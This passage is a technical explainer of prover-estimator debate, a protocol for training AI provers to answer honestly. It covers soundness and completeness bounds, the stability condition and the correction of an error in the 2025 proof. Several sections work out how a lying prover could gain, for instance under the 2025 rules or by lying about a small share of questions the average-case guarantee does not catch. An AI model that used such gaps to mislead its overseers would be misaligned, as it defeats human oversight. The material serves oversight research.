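The estimator stated p_k one round earlier, as the marginal probability of the subclaim the prover picked. The prover's pick and call together tested that earlier distribution. It passed this test too, so this quantity averages less than δ, and the prover's total gain averages less than 2δ. In the last round, a person's verdict replaces the draw. Brown-Cohen and co-authors bound her gain in that round in a similar way, using the rule that everything the prover supplies at the bottom must belong to one fixed proof.

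The initial reward is different because the prover can earn it honestly. Checking whether an answer matches hers is also a test, so an answer drawn from the estimator's opening probability matches hers about as often as the correct answer does. Her average initial reward is therefore at most r^(d+1) times the fraction of questions she answers correctly, plus δ.

The tolerances from all the rounds add up to roughly 2d × δ. Brown-Cohen and co-authors choose δ so that the sum stays below a number η, which can be as small as they like. Since r = 1/ρ, the prover's average payoff is below

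P[correct]/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where P[correct] is the fraction of questions that she answers correctly.

With ρ = 3 and four levels, a prover who is right on 70% of the questions can earn at most 0.0029 + η on average. This bound applies to any decomposition she chooses, including one that splits an easy question into subclaims that neither debater can answer. The completeness guarantee gives an honest prover with a suitable argument about 0.0041.

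The estimator doesn't always need to know the answer to the main question either. Suppose half of the numbers are prime and the prover says "prime" every time. An estimator who starts with a probability of 1/2 for every number would give her the initial reward half the time. She is also right half the time, so this is exactly what the bound allows. If her strategy ran the Miller-Rabin test, the estimator could also use what it revealed, because his tests can query her strategy.

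### Is the estimator's effort comparable?

Brown-Cohen and Irving say that an opponent using "comparable compute" can refute dishonest arguments on average. In the July 2026 version, the estimator's circuit has a size of order

q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²,

where n is the length of the question in bits, and some of the operations are calls to the prover's strategy. The factor 2^(3q) has three sources. The limit on the number of corrections is proportional to 2^q, each correction runs a test on all 2^q combinations of answers, and the estimator then has to state a probability for every combination. The part of the formula that depends only on the number of subclaims grows very quickly.

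| Subclaims under each claim (q) | Combinations of answers (2^q) | q × 2^(3q) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 128 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,536 |
| 5 | 32 | 163,840 |
| 9 | 512 | about 1.2 billion |

The estimator's effort is "comparable" in one sense: the formula measures it in calls to the prover, so if each call takes twice as much computation, the total computation for those calls also doubles. The formula has no term for the difficulty of the subclaims. In ordinary recursive debate, no fixed multiple of the liar's effort would be enough for an honest opponent.

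The word fits the actual numbers much less well. Even with two subclaims, the factor of 128 is multiplied by the terms for length, depth and tolerance. The tolerance, η, has to be very small, because the bound would not separate an honest prover from a dishonest one if η were larger than the difference between their payoffs. For their result about which answers training should favour, Brown-Cohen and co-authors set η = ε/ρ^(d+1), where ε is a small allowed rate of error. With ρ = 3, four levels and ε = 0.1, the term 1/η² is about 5.9 million. With nine subclaims under each claim, the whole bound is about 10^17 × n. The full argument has only 9^4 = 6,561 questions at the bottom, so writing it all out would take far less computation than the bound allows.

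Deeper debates do not necessarily reverse that comparison. With this choice of η, each extra level multiplies the bound on the estimator by about ρ² and the size of the full argument by up to q, so the bound grows more slowly than the argument only if ρ² is less than q. In the example with nine tests, both are 9.

These figures are upper limits that cover every possible prover, and an estimator may need much less against a particular one. In the factoring case, he needs one primality test and some simple arithmetic. The proof may also set the limits higher than necessary. An earlier version of the paper, in which the estimator gave his probabilities one subclaim at a time, had 2^(2q) where the current version has 2^(3q).

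There is some reason to think that an exponential dependence on q will remain. Chen, Chung and Liao (2018), in *On the Complexity of Simulating Auxiliary Input*, studied a closely related problem in cryptography, where a simulator must imitate a short string of hidden bits well enough to pass a set of tests. For a string of ℓ bits and tolerance ε, their simulator is about 2^ℓ/ε² times as complex as the tests. They also proved that no simulator can do much better if it uses the tests only by running them and satisfies one other mild condition. Replacing ℓ with the number of subclaims suggests that a better proof might reduce 2^(3q) to something near 2^q, or 512 for nine subclaims. But their result concerns a different problem, and Brown-Cohen and co-authors leave open whether the estimator's size has a lower limit when ρ is fixed.

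### An estimator that nobody knows how to build

Brown-Cohen and co-authors state that nobody can run their correction procedure. To check whether a test distinguishes the estimates from the true answers, the procedure has to calculate the test's average on the true answers. In the factoring case, those answers include which interval contains the factor, and computing them for all the questions would take exponential time. The procedure also has to search a very large set of tests for one that succeeds. The proof shows that a short enough list of corrections exists, but it gives no feasible way to find it.

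This problem is less severe in the setting Dwork and colleagues had in mind. A hospital can't compute in advance whether a patient will survive five years, but after five years it has a record. Their algorithms use such records as samples of the truth and only need to estimate each test's average from them. *Defensive Generation* (2026) looks for computationally efficient algorithms of this kind, and it also judges a model against observed data. A debate about hard subclaims has no such records, because nobody ever learns the answers to most of them.

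In special cases, a developer could collect the records. A developer who multiplies two primes knows where the product's factors are, and could use many such products to train an estimator for the factoring case. The developer could then learn that the smaller prime always lies in the last three of nine equal intervals. This is the planting trick from the 2024 work on oracles, and it has the same limits.

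In a comment on the forum post, Jacob Pfau asked Barnes whether she doubted the result because the mere existence of small estimator circuits might be "too weak to be practically relevant". She replied that her concern had always been with completeness. Pfau's question is still reasonable. The theorem removes a serious obstacle, because a proof that no small estimator existed would have ruled out the protocol. But developers would have to find an estimator through ordinary training, and the theorem doesn't show whether that would succeed or how long it would take.

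### A guarantee about averages

The soundness bound holds on average over questions drawn from a fixed distribution and over the random draws within each debate, so it doesn't guarantee that the payoff from a single debate shows whether the prover lied.

The factoring case shows how misleading a single payoff can be. Suppose the debate has four levels, and the prover calls every probability about right until the last round, where she calls 6,560/6,561 too low. In 6,560 debates out of 6,561, the person confirms that the final number does not divide x, and she gains 1/6,561. In the remaining one, the final number is the factor, and she loses almost 1. Only the average over thousands of debates shows that her lie gains her nothing. Brown-Cohen and co-authors describe the payoff as imperfectly correlated with correctness. They believe any analysis of this kind has to be about averages, but leave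 open how to state and prove that.

An average can also hide lies about a small class of questions. If the prover lies about a fraction γ of all questions, the bound on her payoff falls by γ/ρ^(d+1). The tolerance η is set to ε/ρ^(d+1), so the fall is smaller than the tolerance whenever γ is less than ε. With ε = 0.1, the theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a prover loses anything by answering 95% of questions correctly and lying about the other 5%, even if those are the questions that matter most. Developers could lower ε to catch rarer lies, but the bound on the estimator's size grows with 1/ε², so reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 makes that bound a hundred times larger.

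## What is the stability condition, and why does an honest prover need it?

The soundness bound applies to any decomposition a prover might choose, including one that fails if a single subclaim fails. The completeness guarantee gives an honest prover a minimum average payoff, but only for arguments that still hold despite small errors. Without that restriction, an estimator could reject a true claim by slightly doubting each of its subclaims, and the prover would gain very little by exposing any one of those doubts.

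### How far errors can spread

Brown-Cohen and co-authors measure an argument's tolerance for error with the stability parameter ρ. Take a claim and the true answers to its q subclaims. Then take any joint distribution over the answers in which each subclaim, considered alone, has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. The decomposition is ρ-stable at this claim if, for every ε above 0 and every such distribution,

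probability that the claim comes out wrong ≤ ρ × ε.

The same must hold at every other claim that a debate with this prover might reach. Developers choose a value of ρ before the debate because it determines the reward ratio. An argument qualifies if it is stable for that value.

The limit has to hold however the errors are correlated, because the estimator chooses the correlations. Suppose a true claim needs all nine of its subclaims, and each is wrong with probability 0.1. If the errors are independent, at least one occurs about 61% of the time. If no two errors ever occur together, at least one occurs 90% of the time. The figure can't be any higher, because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the nine separate chances. The smallest ρ that works for this claim is therefore 9. (The June 2025 version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities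 instead, and the error in its main theorem came from that definition.)

By the same reasoning, ρ never has to be larger than q. ρ also can't be smaller than 1 if the answers can change the result. If the estimator gives probability ε to a combination of answers that changes the result, and 1 − ε to the true combination, then no subclaim is off by more than ε, but the claim comes out wrong with probability ε.

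Majority votes fall between these limits. In the nine speed tests example, six subclaims were true, and the estimator had to get at least two of them wrong at once to overturn the majority. The errors on those six therefore added up to at least twice the chance of a wrong result, which gives ρ = 6/2 = 3. The same calculation applies to the other majorities of nine.

| True subclaims out of nine | Errors needed to overturn the majority | ρ |
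|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.33 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

Brown-Cohen and co-authors use the example of a drug that two thirds of the published studies support. Overturning that majority takes errors in a sixth of all studies. If those errors are spread evenly over the supporting studies, each supporting study is wrong with probability (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4, which gives ρ = 4. With only nine studies, a sixth would be one and a half, so the estimator needs two errors, and ρ is 3. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) contrast the two-thirds case with a claim that only 50 of 99 papers support. One mistaken paper overturns that majority, so ρ is 50.

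Stability depends on the true answers as well as on the rule for combining them. Suppose the question is whether a program handles all nine test cases. If it does, ρ is 9. If it fails on one case, the right answer is no, and the estimator can overturn it only by misstating the failing case, so ρ is 1. With a protocol set for ρ = 3, an honest prover can argue stably that the program has a fault, but she would need a different decomposition to argue stably that it has none.

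Brown-Cohen and co-authors consider stability a natural demand when the evidence consists of imprecise human judgments. Suppose, for example, that an argument has two levels, and each of the 81 verdicts at the bottom has a 1% chance of being wrong. If the argument needs every verdict to be right and the errors are independent, there is only a 44% chance that it gets them all. If each level is instead a majority vote with ρ = 3, the verdict on the top claim is wrong at most 3 × 3 × 1% = 9% of the time, even if the errors are correlated. But mathematical proofs do need every step, so the stability condition excludes them along with careless arguments.

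### Counting the ways to overturn a claim

Complexity theorists call this quantity fractional block sensitivity. *On Fractional Block Sensitivity* (Kulkarni and Tal, 2013) relates it to several other measures of how hard a yes-or-no function is to evaluate. In a debate, a block is a set of subclaims, and it is sensitive if reversing the answers to all of them changes the result.

Ordinary block sensitivity is the largest number of sensitive blocks that share no subclaims. When six of nine subclaims are true, any two of the six form a sensitive block. The six divide into three separate pairs, so block sensitivity is 3. When seven are true, a sensitive block needs three of them. Only two separate triples fit, so block sensitivity is 2.

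The fractional version lets blocks overlap. Each sensitive block gets a weight, and the weights of the blocks containing any one subclaim can add up to at most 1. Fractional block sensitivity is the largest possible total weight. Seven true subclaims form 35 triples, and each subclaim belongs to 15 of them, so every triple can have a weight of 1/15. The total is then 35/15 ≈ 2.33, the value of ρ in the table.

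The two quantities are the same because an estimator who misstates the answers is in effect assigning a probability to each block he might get wrong. The error in a subclaim's marginal probability is the total probability of the blocks that contain it. The probability that the claim comes out wrong is the total probability of the sensitive blocks. Dividing these probabilities by ε gives the weights in the definition. The consistent liar in the speed-test example used this construction when he put a probability of 0.267 on each of three separate pairs, for a total of 0.8.

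The matching upper limit comes from giving each subclaim a weight so that every sensitive block weighs at least 1 in total. With six true subclaims out of nine, a weight of 1/2 on each of the six is enough, for a total of 3. Whenever the claim comes out wrong, the wrong answers form a sensitive block and so weigh at least 1. If each answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the wrong answers weigh at most 3ε on average, so the claim comes out wrong with probability at most 3ε. The smallest possible total for such weights always equals the largest total from weighting blocks, by linear programming duality.

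These weights also give a way to check an argument at random. Suppose a debater states that a particular six of nine subclaims are true, when most of the nine are false. The debater's wrong answers carry at least 1 of the total weight of 3, so a checker who picks a subclaim at random in proportion to the weights has at least a one in three chance of finding a wrong answer. Kulkarni and Tal report that, up to a constant factor, fractional block sensitivity equals the number of answers such a checker must inspect on average to reject a false result at least half the time without ever rejecting the true answers. A small ρ is therefore a numerical form of the property Barnes and Christiano asked for in 2020, that an argument stay correct unless it has many flaws.

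### What an unstable argument does to an honest prover

A constructed example shows what goes wrong without stability. The protocol is set for ρ = 3, so r is 1/3, and the debate has two levels. The prover's claim is true, but it depends on all nine of its subclaims, and each of those depends on all nine of its own subclaims. The initial reward is 1/27, and the rounds have weights of 1/9, 1/3 and 1, in that order. An honest estimator leaves the prover with a reward of 1/27, or 0.037.

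Now the estimator opens at 0.2. In round 2, he gives a probability of 0.2 to the combination in which all nine subclaims are true, and divides the other 0.8 equally among the nine combinations with one false subclaim. This agrees with his opening figure, so the prover gains nothing on average. Each subclaim is off by only 0.8/9 = 0.089. He divides the doubt again in round 1, which reduces the error per subclaim to about 0.01. When a person confirms a bottom-level claim, the prover gains that 0.01. With 0.007 from the opening, her total is 0.017, less than half what she would have received from an honest estimator. If the argument had been stable, the same opening lie would have raised her total to at least 0.096.

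The table adds two strategies. The prover follows the strategy from the completeness proof throughout, so she always says the estimator's probabilities are too low.

| What the estimator does | Initial reward | Round 2 | Round 1 | Last round | Prover's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth throughout | 0.037 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.037 |
| Opens at 0.2 and spreads the doubt evenly | 0.007 | 0 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.017 |
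| Opens at 0 and spreads the doubt evenly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Opens at 1, then says at each level that exactly one subclaim is false | 0.037 | −0.111 | −0.296 | 0.111 | −0.259 |

In the last row, the prover ends with a negative total reward even though she honestly defended a true claim. The estimator earns a large reward each time his new probabilities contradict his old ones, and at the end she is rewarded only for his remaining error of 1/9. She could avoid these losses by calling every estimate about right, but then she would earn only the initial reward, which he can reduce to zero by starting with an estimate of 0.

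The estimator gives the same probabilities here that it used to defeat the false primality claim. They were reasonable in that case because nobody could locate the factor. Here the estimator is being dishonest, even though each marginal probability it gives is close to the truth. Barnes and Christiano had found the same resemblance between honest and obfuscated arguments about physics. Brown-Cohen and co-authors conclude that their protocol cannot distinguish true claims from false ones when the decomposition is unstable.

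Developers could make this argument meet the stability condition by setting ρ to 9. The opening lie at 0.2 would then raise the prover's total from 0.0014 to about 0.010, so the estimator would do better to tell the truth. But the prover's reward for a true answer would be 27 times smaller than before. Any argument is stable if ρ equals the number of subclaims, so the condition is useful only when ρ can be much smaller than that number.

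### The completeness theorem

The theorem allows for a fraction γ of exceptional questions. Suppose that on at least 1 − γ of the questions, one available prover strategy answers everything in the decomposition correctly, and that on at least 1 − γ the decomposition is ρ-stable with that prover. Then some available prover strategy earns an average of at least

1/ρ^(d+1)

on at least 1 − 2γ of the questions, against every estimator, however much computation he uses. If γ is 0.05, the guarantee covers at least 90% of questions. For each question it covers, the average is only over the random draws in the debate, whereas the soundness bound also averages over questions.

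In the proof, the prover follows the strategy from the speed-test example. Anything the estimator gains from a new error in one round, he loses in the next, and for two levels the whole sum is short enough to write out. Let e₃ be the error in his opening probability, and let e₂ and e₁ be the largest errors among the marginal probabilities he gives in rounds 2 and 1. Stability limits his gain in round 2 to r² × (ρe₂ − e₃), which is re₂ − r²e₃ because r × ρ = 1, and round 1 works the same way. Compared with telling the truth throughout, he gains at most

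r³e₃ + (re₂ − r²e₃) + (e₁ − re₂) − e₁ = r³e₃ − r²e₃.

The first term is the estimator's gain from the opening lie, and the term just before the equals sign is his loss from the person's verdict. Every error except the opening one cancels, for any number of levels. An opening lie of size e gains him at most r^(d+1) × e but loses him r^d × e, and later lies gain him nothing. He therefore does best by telling the truth, which leaves the prover r^(d+1), or 1/ρ^(d+1). The last formula in Brown-Cohen and co-authors' proof appears to contain a slip, since it adds an error with index 0 where the sum requires subtracting the one with index 1, but this does not affect the conclusion.

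Without stability, the estimator's gain in a round could be larger than this, and the terms would no longer cancel. In the unstable example, an error of 1/9 in the subclaims made the claim certain to be wrong, while the calculation with ρ = 3 allows for only a one in three chance of that.

### Questions the prover must be able to answer

The prover can follow this strategy only if she knows the answers. Brown-Cohen and co-authors therefore require the decomposition to be provable by the prover, meaning that a single strategy available to her correctly supplies every piece of the implicit proof, answers every subclaim, and answers the main question. With nine subclaims per claim and four levels, there are 7,380 subclaims in all. She has to judge only 36 of them in a single debate, nine at each level, but the estimator's probabilities influence which 36 come up.

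An argument can be stable without being provable in this sense. Suppose x is composite and the prover honestly says so. She could argue that one of nine intervals below the square root of x contains a factor. When x is the product of two different primes, exactly one interval contains a factor, and the estimator can overturn the claim only by misstating the answer for that interval. This claim has ρ = 1, the most stable value possible. But the prover doesn't know which interval it is. If the estimator gives the original claim a probability of 0 and then does the same for every interval, his answers are consistent, and she can only guess which interval he has wrong.

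She could defend the same answer with a record of the Miller-Rabin test on x. She can check every step, so the argument is provable. But the record is correct only if all its steps are, which makes ρ equal to the number of subclaims. Neither argument meets both requirements for a small ρ. In this case, the record is short enough for the prover to write out in full, so doubly-efficient debate can settle the question instead.

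Exceptions to either requirement have to be very rare, because the prover can lose far more on one bad question than she gains on a good one. In the two-level example, she could lose 0.259 on an unstable argument, seven times the 0.037 that a stable one guarantees her. Brown-Cohen and co-authors' result about which answers training should favour therefore requires each requirement to hold on all but a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of the questions, where ε is the small allowed rate of error. With ρ = 3, four levels and ε = 0.1, that allows one exception in 2,430 questions.

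### True answers that the protocol turns away

Brown-Cohen and co-authors write that they need stability "only for usefulness, not safety". The soundness proof doesn't assume stability, so a dishonest prover gains nothing on average by choosing an unstable decomposition. But an honest prover may have the right answer and be able to answer every subclaim, yet have only unstable ways to break the question down. Debate training then doesn't reliably reward the prover for telling the truth.

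An honest prover doesn't need every possible argument to be stable, because she chooses which one to present. Suppose she could show that a program runs faster either by tracing every instruction or by taking the majority result of nine timings. One wrong step breaks the trace, but the majority can still be right if a few timings are wrong. An estimator can exploit the trace's fragility, so the prover gets less reward for presenting it, and training should teach her to present the timings.

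Developers can also use the guaranteed payoff as a check on training. If the prover's average payoff reaches about 1/ρ^(d+1) against an estimator as good as the one in the soundness theorem, the theorem implies that most of her answers are right. The same average against a weaker estimator would be much less informative. A low average could come from false answers, true answers with unstable support, or subclaims the prover can't answer.

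### How large the difference in reward is

Training also requires a noticeable difference in reward between honest and dishonest provers. In ordinary recursive debate, an opponent who picks subclaims at random finds a single hidden flaw with probability 1/q^d. In prover-estimator debate, the payoff gap between an honest prover and one who often lies is of order 1/ρ^d. Brown-Cohen and co-authors conclude that developers would start to see a useful signal after about ρ^d debates instead of q^d.

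The saving depends on how errors combine across levels. Kulkarni and Tal cite a result that when the outputs of one function become the inputs of another, the fractional block sensitivity of the whole is at most the product of the two functions' sensitivities. If each level has sensitivity at most ρ, an argument with d levels therefore has sensitivity at most ρ^d. With nine subclaims under each claim and four levels, this bound is about 10 if every vote is unanimous, 81 if each vote splits six to three, and 625 if each splits five to four. If every subclaim must hold, it is 6,561, the same as for random search.

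The halving decomposition, which works for every question in the class, is of this last kind. Each claim needs both of its halves, so ρ is 2, and for a record of 1,024 steps ρ^d is also 1,024. The protocol saves computation only if the prover finds a better decomposition. The saving is also limited because the estimator's computation grows exponentially with q. With nine subclaims, even unanimous majorities reduce ρ only to a fifth of q.

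The figure of ρ^d debates is also rough because it ignores how much the payoffs vary. With ρ = 3 and four levels, the guaranteed reward is 1/243. If payoffs typically differed by as much as 1 from one debate to the next, detecting a difference of 1/243 in the average would take about 243², or 59,000, debates. The payoffs may vary much less, as they do when the estimator's probabilities are all close to 0 or 1.

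### Whether another protocol could avoid the condition

Brown-Cohen and co-authors left open whether stability is necessary. Li and colleagues, who include four of that paper's six authors, have since given a partial answer in their work on sensitive debates. They first built a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The first debater breaks the claim into subclaims and answers each one. The second debater calculates the fractional block sensitivity at those answers, and the first debater loses at once if the sensitivity is above the chosen ρ. Otherwise, the second debater picks a subclaim at random, using the weights on the subclaims. The debate continues from that subclaim until it reaches a bottom-level question, which a person judges.

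An honest first debater with a suitable argument always wins. A false answer to any question loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 3 and d = 4 levels, that is 1 in 81, so about 371 repetitions would catch a false answer 99% of the time. The second debater doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, or anything about the first debater's strategy. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, the soundness proof uses an estimator tailored to one particular prover.

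Li and colleagues then proved that no protocol can do much better under certain assumptions. Their result covers decompositions with d levels in which every bottom-level question is different and every claim has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ at the true answers. It assumes that the second debater is honest and sees the whole decomposition. To reach the right result with probability at least 1 − ε, that debater and the judge must together consult human judgment at least (1 − 2ε) × ρ^d times. For 90% reliability with nine subclaims per claim and four levels, that means at least 65 times if ρ is 3, and about 5,250 if every subclaim must hold.

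The count includes the debater's own predictions of what a person would say, which is why doubly-efficient debate fits the result. In that protocol, a person may answer only one question, but the honest debater has to check the entire argument first.

The theorem treats human judgment as a black box, so the debaters can learn about it only by asking questions. Cryptographers and complexity theorists have built stronger protocols for ordinary computations by using their internal structure, but Li and colleagues think this is implausible for human judgment, since it would amount to reading the code behind a person's verdicts. They suggest that there may be other ways to relax the black-box assumption, or that the second debater might exploit the limits on what the first can compute.

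## Can independent evidence make an argument stable, and what did the 2026 correction change?

The stability condition is useful only if honest provers can find arguments that meet it. In the June 2025 version of their paper, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras offered a general way to build such arguments by gathering many independent pieces of evidence for every human judgment and taking a majority vote. The July 2026 version omits this result. It also replaces the definition of stability that the result used, because that definition had led to an error in the main theorem.

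### Stability as the 2025 version defined it

In the 2025 protocol, the estimator went through the subclaims in order, and the probability it gave the third could depend on whether the first two were true. A decomposition was (ε, ρ)-stable if, whenever all of these conditional probabilities were within ε of the correct ones, the probability they implied for the claim above was within ρ × ε of the truth.

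Here ρ was below 1, so the error in the main claim had to be smaller than the error in the subclaims. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's example, an estimator who believes each subclaim with 90% probability should believe the main claim with, say, 95%, which corresponds to ε = 0.1 and ρ = 1/2. In a comment on their post, Barnes called the definition "pretty strong", since it ruled out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step.

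The definition also restricted the estimator less visibly. Suppose a majority vote is taken over nine speed tests, all of which favour the new version of a program, and the estimator gives the first test a 10% chance of favouring the old version. He must also estimate how likely the second test is to favour the new version if the first did not. That estimate must also be within 0.1 of the truth, so it must be at least 90%, and he can't claim that the tests fail together without breaking the limit.

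If errors must be independent, the worst case is that each of the nine tests fails 10% of the time. Five or more then fail only 0.09% of the time, far below the 5% that ρ = 1/2 allows. The July 2026 definition allows any correlation between errors, so the same vote has ρ = 1.8, and errors of 10% can make the claim wrong 18% of the time.

### A vote at every step

The 2025 construction adapts the mathematician John von Neumann's method for building reliable computers out of unreliable parts. He copied each part several times and decided the output by a vote among the copies. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras did the same with the parts of an argument.

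The construction starts with an argument written as a circuit. Each gate takes w inputs and requires either all of them or at least one of them to be true, and people answer the questions at the bottom. The construction assumes that every human judgment has s independent pieces of supporting evidence. It replaces each input to a gate with κ copies of the argument for that input, each using separate evidence. The copies vote, and the gate combines the results of the w votes. One round of debate covers a gate and the votes that feed it, so each claim has q = w × κ subclaims.

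There are enough copies that a vote fails with probability at most ε/(2w), even if every subclaim is wrong with probability 3ε/2. Adding this up over the w votes gives at most ε/2, which is why ρ is 1/2.

The number of subclaims and the amount of evidence needed both grow quickly. One example is an argument with ε = 0.1 and as many bottom-level questions as the original question has bits. If the unspecified constant in the formula for w is 1, each gate has 80 inputs and each vote has 33 copies, so each claim has 2,640 subclaims. Each level also multiplies the evidence needed by 33. An argument with two levels and 6,400 human judgments needs 1,089 independent pieces of evidence for each judgment, and one with three levels needs 35,937 for each.

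The number of subclaims is a constant in the theory, so none of this affects the theorem as questions get longer. But the 2025 bound on the estimator's size contained the factor 2^(2q), which has about 1,590 digits for 2,640 subclaims. A more careful proof might need fewer copies, but the construction would be practical only with far fewer.

The proof also requires each vote to be right with probability above 1 − ε/(4n), regardless of the other votes, where n is the length of the question. With n = 6,400 and ε = 0.1, that allows about one error in 256,000 votes. Evidence this reliable hardly needs a vote to correct it, and the vote is there to absorb the estimator's misstatements, which may be as large as 10% on every piece.

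Voting also changes the question under debate to what the majority of the evidence supports, and the soundness guarantee applies to this new question. The new and original questions almost always have the same answer if the evidence is as reliable and independent as the proof assumes. If the pieces of evidence share a fault, the answers can differ, and training would then reward the prover for giving the wrong answer to the original question.

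Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras warned that consulting the human-judgment oracle cannot show whether pieces of evidence are independent. Developers would have to establish independence in some other way, and the safety of the construction depends on it. Elsewhere in the theory, an unstable argument reduces only usefulness. Brown-Cohen and Irving asked whether a person given three pieces of evidence for a claim could accurately say if the truth-values of those pieces are independent. They left open whether stable arguments exist under weaker assumptions and when people can find independent evidence in practice.

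### When the evidence shares a fault

Suppose a claim about a drug depends on 33 studies, and each study is wrong one time in ten. If the errors are independent, a majority of the studies are wrong for about two in a billion such claims. Now suppose that all 33 studies relied on the same blood test, which gives misleading results for one drug in ten, and that they have no other faults. Each study is still wrong one time in ten, but they are all wrong about the same drugs, so the majority is also wrong one time in ten. Adding a hundred more studies that use the same test would not lower that rate.

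An unreviewed forum note, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, examines this kind of shared blind spot. Its author has no background in debate protocols and asks others to check the argument. The note accepts the 2025 theorem about stable decompositions, given its assumptions, and examines what happens when independence fails. Checking the studies one at a time would show the same error rate whether or not independence holds.

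The table compares three patterns of error in which each vote has a 10% chance of being wrong. The last column gives the highest chance of a wrong majority that any pattern of errors can produce.

| Number of votes | Independent errors | All votes fail together | Worst possible pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 10% | 18% |
| 33 | about 0.0000002% | 10% | 19.4% |

In the worst pattern, only a bare majority of the votes fail at once, since further errors would not change the outcome. With nine votes, five randomly chosen votes fail together 18% of the time, so each vote is wrong in 18% × 5/9 = 10% of cases. The July 2026 definition gives these figures for unanimous votes. As the number of votes grows, ρ approaches 2, so the chance of a wrong majority can come close to twice the error rate of a single vote.

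Much weaker correlations also limit what extra evidence can add. Let N votes each be wrong with probability p, and let c be the correlation between the errors of any two of them. The share of wrong votes then has variance

p(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)c)/N.

For M independent votes, the variance is p(1 − p)/M. The two are equal when

M = N/(1 + (N − 1)c).

If c is 0.01, 100 votes are worth about 50 independent ones, and 1,000 are worth 91. M never exceeds 1/c = 100, however many votes there are. A correlation this small is hard to notice. When each vote is wrong 10% of the time, two independent votes are both wrong in 1% of cases, and two votes with a correlation of 0.01 are both wrong in 1.09%. Someone comparing one pair of votes at a time would need tens of thousands of cases with known answers to detect the difference.

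The figure of 100 votes understates the danger, because it describes the spread of the results and says little about how often the majority is wrong. With 100 independent votes, each wrong 10% of the time, the chance of a wrong majority is below one in 10^22. With a correlation of 0.01, the chance can be far higher. Cantelli's inequality limits how often a quantity with a known average and variance V can be far above its average. Here it gives

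chance of a wrong majority ≤ V/(V + (1/2 − p)²).

For a very large number of votes, V is 0.01 × 0.09 = 0.0009, and the limit is 0.56%.

The forum note also derives this limit, but it is inexact in claiming that the worst case is a blind spot in which all votes fail together. With the same error rate and a correlation of 0.01, such a blind spot can occur in only 0.11% of cases. A fault that makes each vote wrong slightly more than half the time can occur in about 0.56% of cases, and with enough votes it makes the majority wrong almost every time it occurs. The same correlation therefore allows about five times as many wrong majorities from this fault as from the blind spot.

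As a partial defence, the note suggests estimating correlations from past debates and refusing to rely on a vote when the limit is too high. But developers would need a long record of cases with known answers, and a dishonest prover could behave well while they collected it.

### Where the 2025 proof went wrong

Chen, Li and Xun, the three authors who joined for the July 2026 version, found and fixed the error. In a footnote to that version, Brown-Cohen and co-authors trace it to the use of conditional probabilities in the definition of stability. They don't say there which step failed, so the account below is a reconstruction from the two versions and the forum post.

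Both completeness proofs use an honest prover who follows the estimator's worst error down through the argument. In the 2025 proof, she waits for one decisive round. Suppose the estimator's probability for a claim is off by at least ε. If all his conditional probabilities for the subclaims are within ε of the truth, then by stability they imply a probability for the claim that is within ρ × ε of the truth. This contradicts his earlier estimate, so the prover collects a reward. Otherwise, his probability for at least one subclaim is off by ε or more, and she takes that subclaim into the next round. The error stays at ε or above until the estimator contradicts himself or a person gives the verdict. The rewards grow so fast that this one gain exceeds everything the prover could have lost before. Brown-Cohen and Irving noted that this requires a reward ratio of at least 1/ε in their convention.

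But the definition covers every conditional probability, and the prover can challenge only some of them. The trusted source draws an answer for each subclaim in turn, so the prover sees the estimator's probability for the fourth test given the three answers drawn, but not what that probability would have been after other answers. The 2025 proof appears to limit the estimator's errors only for the answers drawn, which isn't enough to apply the definition.

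A constructed example shows the gap. All nine speed tests favour the new version, so the correct probability for the claim is 1, but the estimator starts at 0.85. The estimator then says there is a 15% chance that five tests in a row fail, with the run equally likely to start at any of the first five tests. Five failures out of nine would reverse the majority, so these statements are consistent with the estimate of 0.85.

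In 85% of draws, every test favours the new version. In those draws, none of his stated probabilities is off by more than 0.035, well below ε = 0.1, although his figure for the claim is off by 0.15. His larger errors are in the conditional probabilities for the other draws, where he is certain after the first failure that the next four tests will also fail.

In the remaining 15% of draws, the prover can see that certainty and challenge it, so the example doesn't show that she loses on average. It does show that the estimator's figure for the claim can be far off even when the errors along the drawn answers are small. The proof needed small errors there to guarantee a nearly correct figure.

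Conditional probabilities appear to cause a second problem, this time for soundness. In the earlier example of the false claim that x is prime, the estimator's probabilities imply that exactly one of the nine interval claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. When the estimator reaches the ninth claim, the first eight have already been drawn as true or false, so it must assign the ninth a probability of 1 if one of them came out false and 0 if none did.

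Both figures are correct given the drawn answers, but the draw has nothing to do with where the factor really is. Whatever it produces, the ninth interval is free of factors for eight numbers out of nine. Suppose the estimator's figure for the ninth claim becomes the starting probability for the next round, as the 2025 rules seem to require. A lying prover can then always pick the ninth claim, call a figure of 1 too high and call a figure of 0 too low. She gains an average of 1/9 in the first case, which happens eight times in nine, and 8/9 in the second:

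8/9 × 1/9 + 1/9 × 8/9 = 16/81 ≈ 0.20,

multiplied by the weight of the round. She earns this without knowing anything about the factor.

Under the July 2026 rules, the next round starts from his marginal probability for the ninth claim, which is 8/9 regardless of the draw, so her average gain is zero. The footnote mentions only stability, so this may not have been seen as part of the same error, but the new rules remove both problems.

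The definition of stability had to change because the prover can now expose errors only in marginal probabilities, so the new definition has to limit how far those errors spread. The new proof no longer needs errors to stay above a threshold, because gains and losses in successive rounds cancel.

The informal overview in the July 2026 text still uses part of the older explanation, describing a single round in which the estimator's inconsistency outweighs all the prover's earlier losses. The proof in the appendix works by cancellation instead.

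### The price of the correction

The table sets the two versions side by side.

| | June 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that stability limits | In conditional probabilities | In marginal probabilities |
| Value of ρ | Below 1, so errors shrink from level to level | At least 1 if the answers can change the result |
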